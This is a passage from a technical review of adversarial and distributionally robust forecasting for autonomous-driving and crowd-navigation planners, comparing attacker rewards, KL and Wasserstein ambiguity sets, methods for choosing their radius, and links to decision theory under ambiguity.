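The attacker scores candidate attacks with a geometric approximation instead of running the simulator for each one. The car gets one point per metre of progress and ten for finishing, and loses ten for a collision or for leaving the road. Its average return was 29.9 under the attacks the approximation selected, compared with 27.6 under those selected by full simulation. The approximation therefore finds damaging attacks, but not always the worst ones available.

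*World Models as Adversaries* presents Adversarial World Modeling, a system in which the attackers can also react. A learned traffic model moves all road users forward one short step at a time, based on everyone's current position. A label sets whether the model moves a road user normally or as an attacker. The adversary chooses who attacks and how, to minimise the planner's utility, which is progress minus a weighted sum of safety penalties.

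In practice, the game allows at most two attackers. If every vehicle could attack, they could box the car in, and no plan would help. To pick the attackers, the system first runs the scene with everyone behaving normally and scores how much of a threat each road user could pose. It selects a main attacker and then the most promising partner. A classifier estimates the probability that the partner would make things worse for the planner, and if that probability is too low, the main attacker acts alone.

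With two attackers, the system must determine how much damage each one caused. Suppose the planner's utility is 10 in normal traffic, 8 if only a van attacks, 9 if only a motorbike attacks, and 3 if both do. Taking the van out of the joint attack raises the utility from 3 to 9, so the van's individual contribution is 6. The motorbike's is 8 − 3 = 5, and the pair's contribution is 10 − 3 = 7. Each attacker's reward is a weighted sum of its individual contribution and the pair's. The same model can control a vehicle as an attacker or as normal traffic, so the system obtains these numbers by switching the labels and rerunning the scene.

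During training, the reference planner is both a standard and a constraint, because the new planner's loss depends on how much worse it does than the reference planner under the same attack. But the attackers have stopped learning by then, and their own reward was not calculated relative to another planner's performance. They therefore received the same reward for a trap that no planner could escape as for a solvable hazard that did the same damage.

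The table shows which player minimises which quantity. The labels "min" and "max" swap when a game uses rewards instead of costs, but in all six games the adversary makes the defender's result worse.

| Game | What the adversary chooses | Payoff | Who minimises the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kedia and colleagues | Other people's future motion | Planner's cost minus demonstrator's cost | Planner |
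| Agarwal and colleagues | The history the forecaster reads | Extra control cost plus forecasting error, minus a tampering penalty | Forecaster |
| Rigter and colleagues | Next states and rewards in a learned model | Policy's expected reward | Adversary |
| Pinto and colleagues | Forces on the robot | Robot's total reward | Adversary |
| ADV-0 | Another vehicle's trajectory | Car's total reward | Adversary |
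| Adversarial World Modeling | Who attacks, and how they move | Progress minus safety costs | Adversary |

### Every loss, or only collisions

Many earlier systems for adversarial driving rewarded the attacker only for collisions. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* argues for rewarding it with the negative of the driver's whole return. An attacker that looks only for crashes will miss other failures, such as stalling at an intersection or leaving the route. The car may then learn to avoid a few specific crashes and remain weak elsewhere. A crash-seeking attacker can also be so aggressive that it overwhelms the car early in training. ADV-0's attacker caused stalls and route departures as well as collisions.

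Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, had already argued the opposite. A driving reward usually covers speed and comfort as well as safety, so an attacker that minimises the total may only make the ride slower or less comfortable. They use a general-sum game, in which the two players' rewards need not sum to zero. At each step, their car receives its speed divided by the maximum speed, minus 1 if it collides. The attacker receives 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

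The car's reward explains their worry. A run lasts up to 30 steps, so a car at full speed throughout earns 30 points. An attacker with the strict zero-sum reward could take away all 30 by keeping the car at a standstill, but causing a collision would take away 1, or 16 if it also ended the run halfway. That attacker would do best by stalling the car, while Fan and colleagues' attacker earns nothing for doing so.

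ADV-0's scoring can also reward the attacker more for stopping the car than for making it crash. A car that crashes after 40 metres scores 40 − 10 = 30, while one that stops permanently after 20 metres scores only 20. The complaint about comfort is weaker here, because the score used to rank ADV-0's attacks has no comfort term.

Results from *World Models as Adversaries* suggest that a mixed objective leads attackers away from collisions. The paper tested seven planners in normal and then adversarial traffic. On average, the adversarial traffic lowered the planners' progress scores by 4.6 points and their scores for keeping a safe time to collision by 3.6. It lowered their scores for avoiding collisions by only 0.4, and for two planners that score went up. But the attackers also had to move realistically, which would have ruled out some collisions whatever their reward.

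Training results don't settle which reward is better. In the ADV-0 experiments, cars trained against a simple version of the whole-return attacker crashed in 25.8 per cent of test runs, and cars trained against a collision-seeking one crashed in 27.9 per cent, but results typically varied by about 3 points between training runs. Fan and colleagues tested simulated left turns across oncoming traffic. Under the strongest interference, their car succeeded in 87 per cent of runs, against 68 per cent for the best rival method. This doesn't show that the general-sum reward caused the gain, because the rival also trained against a collision-seeking attacker and the methods differed in other ways. Among other differences, the rival's attacker looked only one step ahead, and Fan and colleagues constrained their car's training to limit its collision risk when its readings were accurate and to keep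 its actions similar when they were not.

Fan and colleagues' attacker falsifies the car's readings of its own motion and of nearby vehicles, so it is more like Agarwal and colleagues' adversary than ADV-0's. A false reading may stop a car on an empty road, whereas an attacking vehicle has to get in the car's way. The incentive to stall the car could therefore be stronger in Fan and colleagues' setting than when the attacker is another vehicle.

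Much of the disagreement is about how heavily to weight collisions against lost progress. If the car's reward penalizes a collision no more than losing ten metres of progress, a long stall scores worse than a crash, and an attacker that causes stalls is working as intended. Engineers who think the crash is worse can raise the collision penalty and keep the game zero-sum. Giving the attacker a separate reward spares them the search for the right penalty, but it loses a bound on the car's performance. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's best attack is by definition the worst permitted case for the car's total reward. A collision-seeking attacker gives no such bound, so a car that survives it could still do very badly in other ways, such as freezing, which the attacker is rewarded for causing only when its reward depends on the car's whole return.

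### Road users who are not opponents

Another objection to both kinds of attacker is that real road users aren't trying to hurt the car. A collision harms the other driver too, so they will often slow down to prevent one. An adversary gives way only if that makes things worse for the car, so a planner that prepares for an adversary can't rely on the cooperation that Trautman found robots need in a crowd.

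*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives every road user its own payoff, which penalises colliding or coming too close and rewards progress and comfort, so the game is general-sum and has no attacker. A standard forecaster supplies several candidate trajectories, with probabilities, for each other road user, and a rule-based generator supplies candidates for the car. The algorithm goes through the road users in turn, shifting each one's weight towards the trajectories with the highest payoffs given what everyone else is currently likely to do. After a fixed number of rounds, the result approximates an equilibrium.

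In each round the algorithm multiplies a trajectory's weight by e^(*cR*), where *R* is its payoff and *c* is a confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose the car is trying to merge, and the forecaster predicts that the driver behind will yield with probability 0.3 and hold speed with probability 0.7. The driver's payoff is 0.5 for yielding and −1 for holding speed, which risks a crash. A single round raises the probability of yielding to 0.66 if *c* = 1, but only to 0.37 if *c* = 0.2. An unrestricted adversary would have the driver hold speed every time, and the car might never merge.

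The confidence, *c*, depends on whether the driver's movements so far fit the game or the original forecast better. If the driver has ignored the car, *c* falls and the planner stays close to the original forecast. Distelzweig and colleagues report an 11 per cent improvement over leading planners in lane changes that require this kind of negotiation.

The approach is weakest in the cases where the adversarial games are most useful, such as when a cyclist swerves round a pothole without looking. That cyclist is not weighing a payoff that includes the car. If the cyclist's payoff is −1 for swerving into the car and 0 for riding straight on, one round at full confidence cuts the probability of veering from 0.01 to less than 0.004. At lower confidence the probability falls less, but it never rises above 0.01. With the values in the original cyclist table, a planner using any of these forecasts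 would hold its lane.

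## Keeping hazardous forecasts close to observed behaviour

Kedia and colleagues restrict the forecaster to a distance ball, the set of forecast distributions within a chosen radius of the observed distribution.

The construction comes from distributionally robust optimisation, where decisions are optimised against the worst probability distribution in a set instead of the worst single outcome. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) describes the radius as the degree of robustness. When the radius is zero, the ball contains only its centre, and the problem reduces to ordinary expected-cost planning. It becomes the unrestricted game as the radius grows without limit, because the ball then includes every distribution.

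### From radius to plan

For the cyclist, a ball is just a range of veering probabilities around 0.01. The KL divergence of a forecast probability *q* from the data is

*q* ln(*q*/0.01) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/0.99),

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Under absolute cost, veering never makes a plan cheaper, so the planner can compare its plans at the highest *q* in the ball. Holding the lane then costs 10*q*, nudging away costs 1 + 5*q*, and staying behind costs 4.

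Holding and nudging are equally good for the planner at *q* = 0.2 (0.43 nats from the data), as are nudging and staying behind at *q* = 0.6 (2.09 nats). The planner therefore holds its lane at radii below about 0.43 nats, nudges between 0.43 and 2.09, and stays behind at larger radii. At a radius of 4.61 nats, the ball contains every possible forecast, including one in which the swerve is certain.

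If the forecaster scores the planner relative to a demonstrator who nudges, only the threshold at 0.43 remains. Above it, the planner nudges at any radius, as it does in the relative game without a distance limit. Too large a radius then does much less harm, provided the demonstrator sets a good standard.

Kedia and colleagues limit the average divergence over all contexts, not the divergence in each one. With an average limit of 0.43 nats, the forecaster could predict a swerve with certainty in about nine scenes out of a hundred and copy the data in the rest. It would gain nothing if all the scenes were alike, since each extra nat of divergence in a scene adds less harm than the one before. But if a crash is far more harmful in some scenes than in others, the forecaster can concentrate its divergence in those scenes, and the planner may train on forecasts much further from the data than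 the stated radius suggests.

### The worst forecast under a penalty

In practice, researchers often charge the forecaster for distance instead of forbidding it. Let *p*(*x*) be the observed probability of outcome *x* and *c*(*x*) the cost of the car's plan if *x* happens. The forecaster chooses *q* to maximise

Σ *q*(*x*)*c*(*x*) − *τ* Σ *q*(*x*) ln[*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)],

where *τ*, called the temperature, is the multiplier on the divergence. Moving a little probability from one outcome to another changes this score by the difference between their values of *c*(*x*) − *τ* ln[*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)]. At the best forecast no such move helps, so that expression has the same value for every outcome. Solving for *q* gives

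*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) e^(*c*(*x*)/*τ*) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The worst forecast is the observed distribution with each outcome reweighted by the exponential of its cost, a weighting that also describes one particular attitude to risk.

With two outcomes, the formula multiplies the odds of the costlier one by e raised to the cost difference over *τ*. If the car holds its lane, the difference is 10, and the odds of veering start at 1 to 99:

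| Temperature | Odds multiplied by | Forecast probability of veering | Divergence from the data (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 28 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 148 | 0.60 | 2.09 |

Scoring relative to a demonstrator who nudges cuts the difference from 10 to 5, so the same forecasts then need half the temperature.

The match between temperature and radius in the last column holds for only one plan. At a temperature of 2, the forecaster puts the probability of veering at 0.60 if the car holds its lane and at 0.11 if it nudges. If the car stays behind, both outcomes are equally bad, so the forecast remains at 0.01. In a ball of radius 2.09, the forecaster can use 0.60 against any of the three plans. After subtracting the penalty for distorting the forecast, the worst-case scores at a temperature of 2 are 1.81 for holding, 1.21 for nudging and 4 for staying behind. A planner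 that commits to a single plan therefore clearly prefers to nudge, whereas under the fixed radius it is close to switching to staying behind.

Training could enforce a fixed radius by raising the multiplier when the forecaster exceeded that radius and lowering it when the forecaster was well inside. Kedia and colleagues' algorithm keeps its multiplier, *λ*, fixed. It therefore applies a constant penalty per unit of distance, and the radius depends on how far the forecaster can move before the added penalty outweighs the gain in its objective.

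The exponential formula is also the target for the attacker in ADV-0. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* derives it with the negative of the car's return as the cost and a pretrained traffic model as the centre. Computing *Z* over every trajectory is infeasible, so the system applies the exponential weights only to 32 candidates drawn from the traffic model. A one-in-a-hundred swerve appears among 32 draws only about 28 per cent of the time, and reweighting cannot add it when it is missing. ADV-0 therefore also retrains the generator to produce damaging trajectories more often, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original traffic model.

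Of the temperatures tested, 0.1 produced the best driving. Near zero, the attacker always chose the worst candidate, which probably made early training too hard for the car, while at 5 it was barely adversarial. The effect of a given temperature depends on the scale of the scores. If ADV-0's scores enter the formula at one point per metre of progress, a temperature of 0.1 gives a candidate that reduces the car's progress by one more metre about 22,000 times the weight, so even the best setting would nearly always select the worst candidate.

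### Which distribution comes first

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and Kedia and colleagues use one direction in their constraint and the other in their training loss. The constraint measures the forecast's divergence from the data, which is infinite if the forecast gives any probability to an outcome missing from the data, where *p*(*x*) is zero. The KL ball, the set of forecasts the constraint allows, can therefore include forecasts that make a rare hazard common, but none that add a hazard nobody recorded. The exponential formula can't add one either, because it multiplies *p*(*x*) by a factor, and zero times any factor is zero. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) lists this among the shortcomings of KL balls.

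Apart from a constant, the likelihood term in the training loss is *λ* times the divergence of the data from the forecast. Unrecorded outcomes add nothing to this divergence, so the term penalises the forecaster only for taking probability away from recorded outcomes. If the forecaster gives an unrecorded outcome a probability of 0.2 and scales every other probability down to 0.8 of its former value, the divergence is −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. The constraint as written would forbid the same forecast at any radius.

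Suppose the cost of an unrecorded hazard exceeds that of every other outcome by *G*. A forecaster free to choose any distribution gives the hazard the probability *q* that maximises *Gq* + *λ* ln(1 − *q*), which is *q* = 1 − *λ*/*G*, or zero if *G* is below *λ*. With *λ* = 8, the hazard receives a probability of 0.2 when *G* = 10 and 0.8 when *G* = 40.

So the trained version can prepare a planner for a swerve that never appeared in the recordings, which is much of the game's purpose. But the probability depends only on the harm. A cyclist's swerve and a three-metre sideways leap are equally unrecorded, and the penalty treats them the same if they would do the same damage, so something else has to rule out the leap. For the street recordings, Kedia and colleagues built their forecaster on Trajectron++, a prediction network that can restrict its output to physically feasible movement. Scoring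 relative to the demonstrator also removes some of the incentive to forecast the leap.

The two directions also differ for common behaviour. Under the written constraint, the forecaster can give zero probability to the cyclist staying in lane with a divergence of 4.61 nats. The same forecast has infinite divergence under the trained penalty, because it rules out something people did in 99 scenes out of 100.

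The reversed version is more practical to train. Measuring the forecast against the data requires the true probability of each forecast path in each context, and recordings usually show only one outcome per context. The reversed version needs only the forecaster's own probability for the recorded path, which the network can compute. ADV-0 keeps the constraint's original direction by using its pretrained traffic model as the centre. That model can assign probabilities to paths that nobody drove, but those probabilities reflect how the network generalises rather than observed frequencies.

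In the pedestrian experiments, the forecast for each person was a distribution with a single peak, and the collision cost used only its mean. If the forecast and the data are bell curves of the same width, with means *d* standard deviations apart, the divergence is *d*²/2 nats in both directions. The penalty then works like a limit on physical displacement, and moving the mean by three standard deviations adds 4.5 nats. But if the network can also widen its forecast, the penalty used in training falls to 1.15 nats for the same move, because the wider curve still gives the recorded path a reasonable probability even when its mean is on a collision course. Widening the forecast would not reduce the penalty if the divergence were taken in the direction used in the written constraint.

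The adversarial forecaster's predictions were almost as close to the recorded paths as the maximum-likelihood forecaster's. Its mean error was 0.405 metres against 0.387 on the street recordings, and 0.274 against 0.268 in the crowd simulator. But a few forecasts could still be far off when the average error is small, and a forecast can move towards the robot without ending up further from the recorded path.

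### Moving behaviour by physical distance

Unlike KL divergence, which compares probabilities outcome by outcome, the Wasserstein distance takes into account how similar outcomes are. It measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it remains informative when two distributions have no outcomes in common, while KL divergence can be undefined in that case.

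Suppose a cyclist who stays in lane passes 1.5 metres from the car's path, and one who veers ends up in it. Shifting a probability of 0.2 from staying in lane to veering takes 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 metres of average movement. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 0.3 metres therefore allows the probability of veering to rise from 0.01 to 0.21. It also allows a rise from zero to 0.20, so it includes forecasts of hazards that were never recorded. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018), a radius of zero leaves only the recorded samples, and a radius as large as the greatest distance between two outcomes, here 1.5 metres, brings back pure worst-case planning.

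*Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a ball in ROMI, an alternative to Rigter and colleagues' adversarial world model. The ball contains every model whose average Wasserstein distance from the fitted model is at most *ξ*. Qiao and colleagues state that the worst expected value over the ball can be computed more simply by moving each predicted outcome to the worst point within *ξ* of it and averaging the values at those points.

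The cyclist is a counterexample. Suppose the fitted model predicts with certainty that the cyclist passes 1.5 metres away, and every position has value 0 except the car's path, which has value −10. Suppose also that *ξ* = 0.3 metres. Moving the predicted outcome by up to 0.3 metres doesn't put the cyclist in the car's path, so the simpler procedure gives 0. But the ball includes a model in which the cyclist veers into the path one time in five, and that model has value −2.

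The proof correctly turns the ball into a problem with a single penalty on movement, which limits average movement, but its last step wrongly equates this with a problem in which each outcome has its own limit. The equality does hold exactly for a different measure, the maximum-displacement or ∞-Wasserstein distance, whose radius limits how far any part of the distribution may move. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that version, and *Distributionally Robust Bottleneck Combinatorial Problems* (2020) describes the same ball as letting each recorded data point move by at most the radius. The two balls can give the same answer, for instance when value falls at a constant rate with distance. Otherwise the average-distance ball, which is larger, can contain a worse distribution.

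ROMI's experiments don't depend on the equality. The algorithm samples points around each recorded next state and uses the lowest value among them, which is a sensible approximation for the maximum-displacement ball but protects against a smaller set of models than the paper defines. For a forecaster, the choice between the two distances would determine what the planner learns. Under a maximum displacement of 0.3 metres, every cyclist may drift slightly closer but none can swerve, whereas an average of 0.3 metres allows one cyclist in five to swerve 1.5 metres if the others keep to their recorded paths.

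The following table shows the highest probability of veering under each kind of limit if the car holds its lane, for three observed frequencies of the hazard. The likelihood penalty is the one Kedia and colleagues use in training, applied here to absolute cost.

| Limit on the forecaster | Seen once in 100 scenes | Seen once in a million | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball, forecast against data, 0.43 nats | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
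| KL penalty, temperature 3 | 0.22 | 0.00003 | 0 |
| Likelihood penalty, *λ* = 8 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wasserstein ball, average of 0.3 m | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wasserstein ball, maximum of 0.3 m | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0 |

All the limits except the last have a similar effect on the one-in-a-hundred hazard. For the one-in-a-million hazard, the KL ball allows a probability more than a thousand times higher than the KL penalty does. The penalty multiplies the odds by 28 however rare the hazard is, while the ball lets the forecaster raise the probability until the KL divergence reaches 0.43 nats. Engineers who want very rare events to stay rare should therefore prefer the penalty, and those who want the planner to practise on them need one of the other limits.

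### When a rare extreme takes over

Shen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*, found that Wasserstein balls can give rare extremes too much probability. They study how much capacity to add to a power system. In their small example, demand is 1, 1.5, 2 or 4 units, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.34, 0.30 and 0.01. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.15 lets an adversary move a probability of 0.075 from a demand of 2 to a demand of 4. This raises the probability of the extreme from 0.01 to 0.085, and the best amount of new capacity rises from 0.5 to 1.5 units, the most the example allows.

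Their correction limits a weighted sum of the two measures,

(1 − *β*) × Wasserstein distance + *β* × KL divergence,

with the KL divergence measured from the forecast to the data. With *β* = 0.97, they report that the extreme reaches only 4.79 per cent with all other settings unchanged. That comparison isn't like for like. Putting their corrected distribution into the formula gives a radius of about 0.04, not 0.15. At 0.15 the mixed ball would allow the extreme to reach roughly 10 per cent, more than the Wasserstein ball does. A radius in one measure isn't comparable with the same number in another.

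Their larger test is fairer because it sets both radii at the same confidence level. It uses ten years of wind, solar and demand data on a five-node network. The representative extreme scenario has an observed probability of 2.2 per cent, which the Wasserstein ball raises to 15.0 per cent and the mixed ball to 7.5 per cent. On later data that Shen and colleagues had held back, the plan made with the mixed ball cost 8.5 per cent less than the Wasserstein plan in normal conditions. Unmet demand in extreme conditions was almost the same, at 165 megawatt-hours a day against 166, so the Wasserstein ball's additional pessimism did not make the plan more reliable in this case.

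The drawback of this correction is that it excludes unrecorded hazards. Shen and colleagues prove that any nonzero weight on KL, however small, confines every distribution in the mixed ball to the recorded scenarios. A power company can add an extreme scenario to its list by hand, but engineers who forecast pedestrians would have to add scenarios for every kind of swerve they want the planner to practise on.

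What counts as excessive also differs between a driving game and the power example. With the costs in the cyclist table, a forecaster has to raise the probability of a swerve from 0.01 to 0.2 before the planner nudges at all. Whether that twentyfold increase is excessive depends on whether nudging is right, which can't be determined from the distance measure.

Another weakness of physical distance is that an impossible path can lie close to a possible one. A pedestrian behind a railing may be half a metre from the road and unable to step onto it. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, argue that such limits shouldn't be treated as one more weighted penalty, because a path through a building is invalid, not merely less desirable. Their system, SAGE, first sorts candidate trajectories by whether they comply with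 the map. It learns to prefer any valid trajectory to any invalid one, and it balances harm against realism only among the valid ones. A forecasting game could similarly use a firm rule to exclude impossible behaviour, and a distance ball to keep the frequency of possible behaviour close to what was observed.

### Choosing the radius

The most common method is to try several multipliers and keep the one that works best. Rigter and colleagues chose theirs this way, but Qiao and colleagues found that the result was sensitive to the choice. On a simulated running task, multipliers from 0 to 0.005 made no clear difference to how pessimistic the method was, and training failed at 0.05. ROMI's radius was easier to control on the same task: as Qiao and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 10, the estimated values fell steadily and training did not fail. Engineers can also discuss a radius in physical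 units before training, such as how far a pedestrian might plausibly depart from the predicted path.

In SAGE, Nie and colleagues train two versions of the traffic generator, one that favours harm and one that favours realism, and then blend their parameters. Engineers can make the traffic milder or more aggressive by changing the blend, without retraining the generator, but they still have to decide which blend to train the car on.

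Statistics offers a less arbitrary answer: make the ball just large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence. For KL balls with *m* possible outcomes and *n* independent observations, *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives a radius of

*χ*²/(2*n*),

where *χ*² is the chosen quantile of a chi-square distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. For two outcomes and 95 per cent confidence, that is 1.92/*n*. A hundred recorded scenes give a radius of 0.019 nats, which allows a veering probability of up to 0.035. The car would still hold its lane. The formula reaches 0.43 nats only with four scenes or fewer, far too few to have observed a rate of 0.01 in the first place.

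This is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive the radius from data alone. Uncertainty about how often cyclists veer can't explain why drivers who have passed thousands of them still leave room. If those drivers are right, the reason must lie in the costs or in their attitude to risk, and a confidence level measures neither. The method also fails for the hazards that matter most. If none of the hundred scenes contained a swerve, the true rate could still be 3 per cent, since that rate would produce such a record about one time in twenty. Yet a KL ball centred on zero excludes that rate at every radius.

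Wasserstein balls do include the unrecorded swerve, and *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) shows that a large enough ball gives an upper confidence bound on a decision's loss on new data. The radius that guarantees this is often far too large. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that this radius does not account for how the observed data are spread out and can be pessimistic in high dimensions. In the street recordings, the forecast path for one pedestrian has 24 dimensions, two coordinates for each of twelve positions. The standard bound on the radius is inversely proportional to the 24th root of the sample size, so halving it would take about 17 million times as much data.

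Resampling gives smaller radii. Shen and colleagues draw many artificial datasets from their recorded scenarios, measure how far each one is from the original distribution, and set the radius to the distance that 95 per cent of them stay within. This radius adapts to the data but reflects only the variation among scenarios already recorded.

Using a single radius for every situation is also crude, because a pedestrian beside a bus stop is harder to predict than one on a long straight pavement. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) trains a network to choose the radius from the context. The main term in the training loss is 0.9 times the shortfall when the radius is smaller than the forecast error, and 0.1 times the excess when it is larger. A network that minimises this term learns a radius that covers the error nine times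 out of ten. Further terms penalise large radii and poor decisions.

Guo tested the method on daily investment in 20 large American companies. The learned radius averaged 24.3, against 35.4 for the best fixed one, with slightly lower returns and slightly smaller losses on the worst days. The radius rose in volatile markets, as intended, but it covered the actual error only 75.5 per cent of the time instead of 90. Guo attributes the shortfall partly to the penalty on large radii, yet coverage was the same without that penalty. Without the calibration term, the radius shrank to its minimum, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost money. A car that learned its radius from driving results alone could fail in the same way, because most drives contain no hazard and a small radius would look harmless on all of them.

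For pedestrians, Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, calibrate while the robot is moving. They draw an ellipse around each predicted position, longest in the directions where the predictor has tended to be wrong. The ellipse grows after a miss, when the person falls outside it, and shrinks after a success. With a target of 90 per cent coverage, each miss would enlarge the ellipse nine times as much as each success shrinks it, so the size settles where one prediction in ten is a miss.

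In simulated crowds that moved differently from those in training, the ellipses contained people 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points more often than adaptive circles and covered 60 per cent less area. The robot's collision rate was 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points lower than with the leading earlier methods. Some of that reduction may come from another part of the system, which raises the safety penalty when results in the worst runs deteriorate.

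An ellipse like this is a set of places to avoid, not a set of distributions, so the planner needs no probabilities for the positions inside it. The ellipse also adapts to conditions that no fixed radius could account for. But Li and colleagues cap its size, so it can't always grow enough to meet the coverage target. The target also limits only how often the region misses, not by how much. A cyclist who swerves in one of every hundred scenes can fall outside a 95 per cent region on every swerve without lowering its coverage below the target.

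## Whether an adversarial forecast is a belief

Suppose the car moves slightly away from the cyclist because its forecaster assigns a probability of 0.2 to a swerve, when the recorded rate is 0.01. As a prediction, this is twenty times too high, but the forecaster selected it because it harms the plan, so it may not be a prediction. Decision theorists debated a similar question long before anyone trained a forecaster this way, because in several of their theories people act on unfavourable probabilities.

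Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treated every statistical decision as a zero-sum game. The experimenter picks a rule for turning observations into decisions, Nature picks the true probability distribution, and the experimenter incurs the expected loss. Wald admitted that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" that loss, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did, since the experimenter doesn't know Nature's choice. On this view, the opponent is a device for choosing a cautious rule, and its moves aren't evidence of what will happen.

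### A set of probabilities

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) contains the best-known argument that people don't always act on a single probability. In its example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| The bet wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 |
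| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and also prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. No probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, since yellow is in both bets. Together, the choices violate Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two actions should not depend on outcomes where both pay the same. Ellsberg reports that many people, including Savage, stood by their choices after thinking them over.

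Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave this behaviour a foundation. Their decision-maker holds a set of probability distributions and values each action at its lowest expected utility over the set. They proved that preferences take this form exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms, most of them standard. The one they weakened is independence. In its classical form, a person who prefers *f* to *g* must also prefer

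*αf* + (1 − *α*)*h* to *αg* + (1 − *α*)*h*

for every third action *h* and every *α* between 0 and 1, where the mixture is a lottery between the two actions. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when *h* pays the same whatever happens.

The restriction allows for hedging. A bet on black might have no chance of winning, and the same is true of a bet on yellow. But tossing a coin to choose between them wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains. Classical independence would make the coin toss as good as either bet. A further axiom, uncertainty aversion, lets the coin toss be better.

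With costs in place of utilities, the set corresponds to the distance ball. Gilboa and Schmeidler show that preferences determine the set uniquely, unless the person is indifferent between all actions. So if a planner of this kind has a belief, the belief is the whole ball, and the adversarial forecast is only the member of the ball under which a particular plan does worst. The theorem can't justify the size of the ball, because Gilboa and Schmeidler infer the set from a person's choices, whereas engineers choose a radius and derive the planner's choices from it.

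### The same caution without an adversary

Economists use a similar game for a decision-maker who has a model but distrusts it. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, connect this approach, called robust control, to two kinds of preference, "constraint" and "multiplier". Constraint preferences confine a fictitious opponent to a ball around the decision-maker's model. Multiplier preferences instead penalize the opponent in proportion to the KL divergence from that model (*Multiplier Preferences*).

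The penalty version has a useful property. Let *p* be the trusted forecast, *q* the opponent's forecast, *c*(*x*) the plan's cost under outcome *x*, and *τ* the temperature. Then

max over *q* of {Σ *q*(*x*)*c*(*x*) − *τ* KL(*q* ‖ *p*)} = *τ* ln Σ *p*(*x*)e^(*c*(*x*)/*τ*).

To prove it, start from the exponentially reweighted forecast, *q\**(*x*) = *p*(*x*)e^(*c*(*x*)/*τ*)/*Z*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

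*c*(*x*) = *τ* ln *Z* + *τ* ln[*q\**(*x*)/*p*(*x*)].

Put this in place of the cost, and the opponent's score for any forecast *q* becomes

*τ* ln *Z* − *τ* KL(*q* ‖ *q\**).

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when *q* = *q\**, so the best possible score is *τ* ln *Z*. *Z*, the number that makes the probabilities in *q\** add up to one, is the sum on the right-hand side of the claim.

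That side contains only the trusted forecast, with no opponent. At a temperature of 2, it gives 2 ln(0.99 + 0.01e⁵) = 1.81 for a car that holds its lane, the same as the worst-case score. A planner facing the penalised adversary therefore chooses the same plan as one that keeps the probability at 0.01 and minimises the average of e^(*c*/*τ*). The second planner is risk-averse, because it treats one large cost as worse than several small ones with the same total. Nobody could tell from the plan alone whether the car expects swerves or is merely very averse to collisions.

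*Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting* (Nishimura, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) describes a crowd-navigation controller built on the exponential form. The controller draws 30 forecasts per person from Trajectron++, the network that Kedia and colleagues also used, and replans every tenth of a second. In a simulated crossing with one pedestrian, the robot yielded more often as its risk aversion increased. Raising or widening the collision penalty made the robot keep a greater distance but did not consistently make it yield more often. In replays of real crowds, risk aversion made the robot's closest distance to a person 11 to 24 per cent less variable. But in the densest scene, with 36 to 54 pedestrians at a time, the risk-averse robot could not approach its goal, a failure that pessimistic forecasts can also cause.

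Nishimura and colleagues explain the objective by approximating it as the average cost plus the variance of the cost divided by 2*τ*, which holds when the variance is small relative to the temperature *τ*. The approximation works poorly for rare hazards. At a temperature of 2, it gives 0.35 for holding the lane and 1.11 for nudging, so the car would hold. The exact scores are 1.81 for holding and 1.21 for nudging, so the car would nudge.

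The equivalence also has limits in practice. With only 30 samples, the controller will usually miss a one-in-a-hundred swerve, as ADV-0's reweighting does. An adversary that searches for harmful behaviour might find the swerve. The derivation also doesn't cover the reversed divergence that Kedia and colleagues use in training, which allows the forecast to include hazards absent from the recorded data. However risk-averse a planner is, it won't guard against an outcome to which its own forecast gives zero probability. Because the trained adversary adds such outcomes to the forecast, it does more than change the planner's attitude to risk.

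### An uncalibrated forecast

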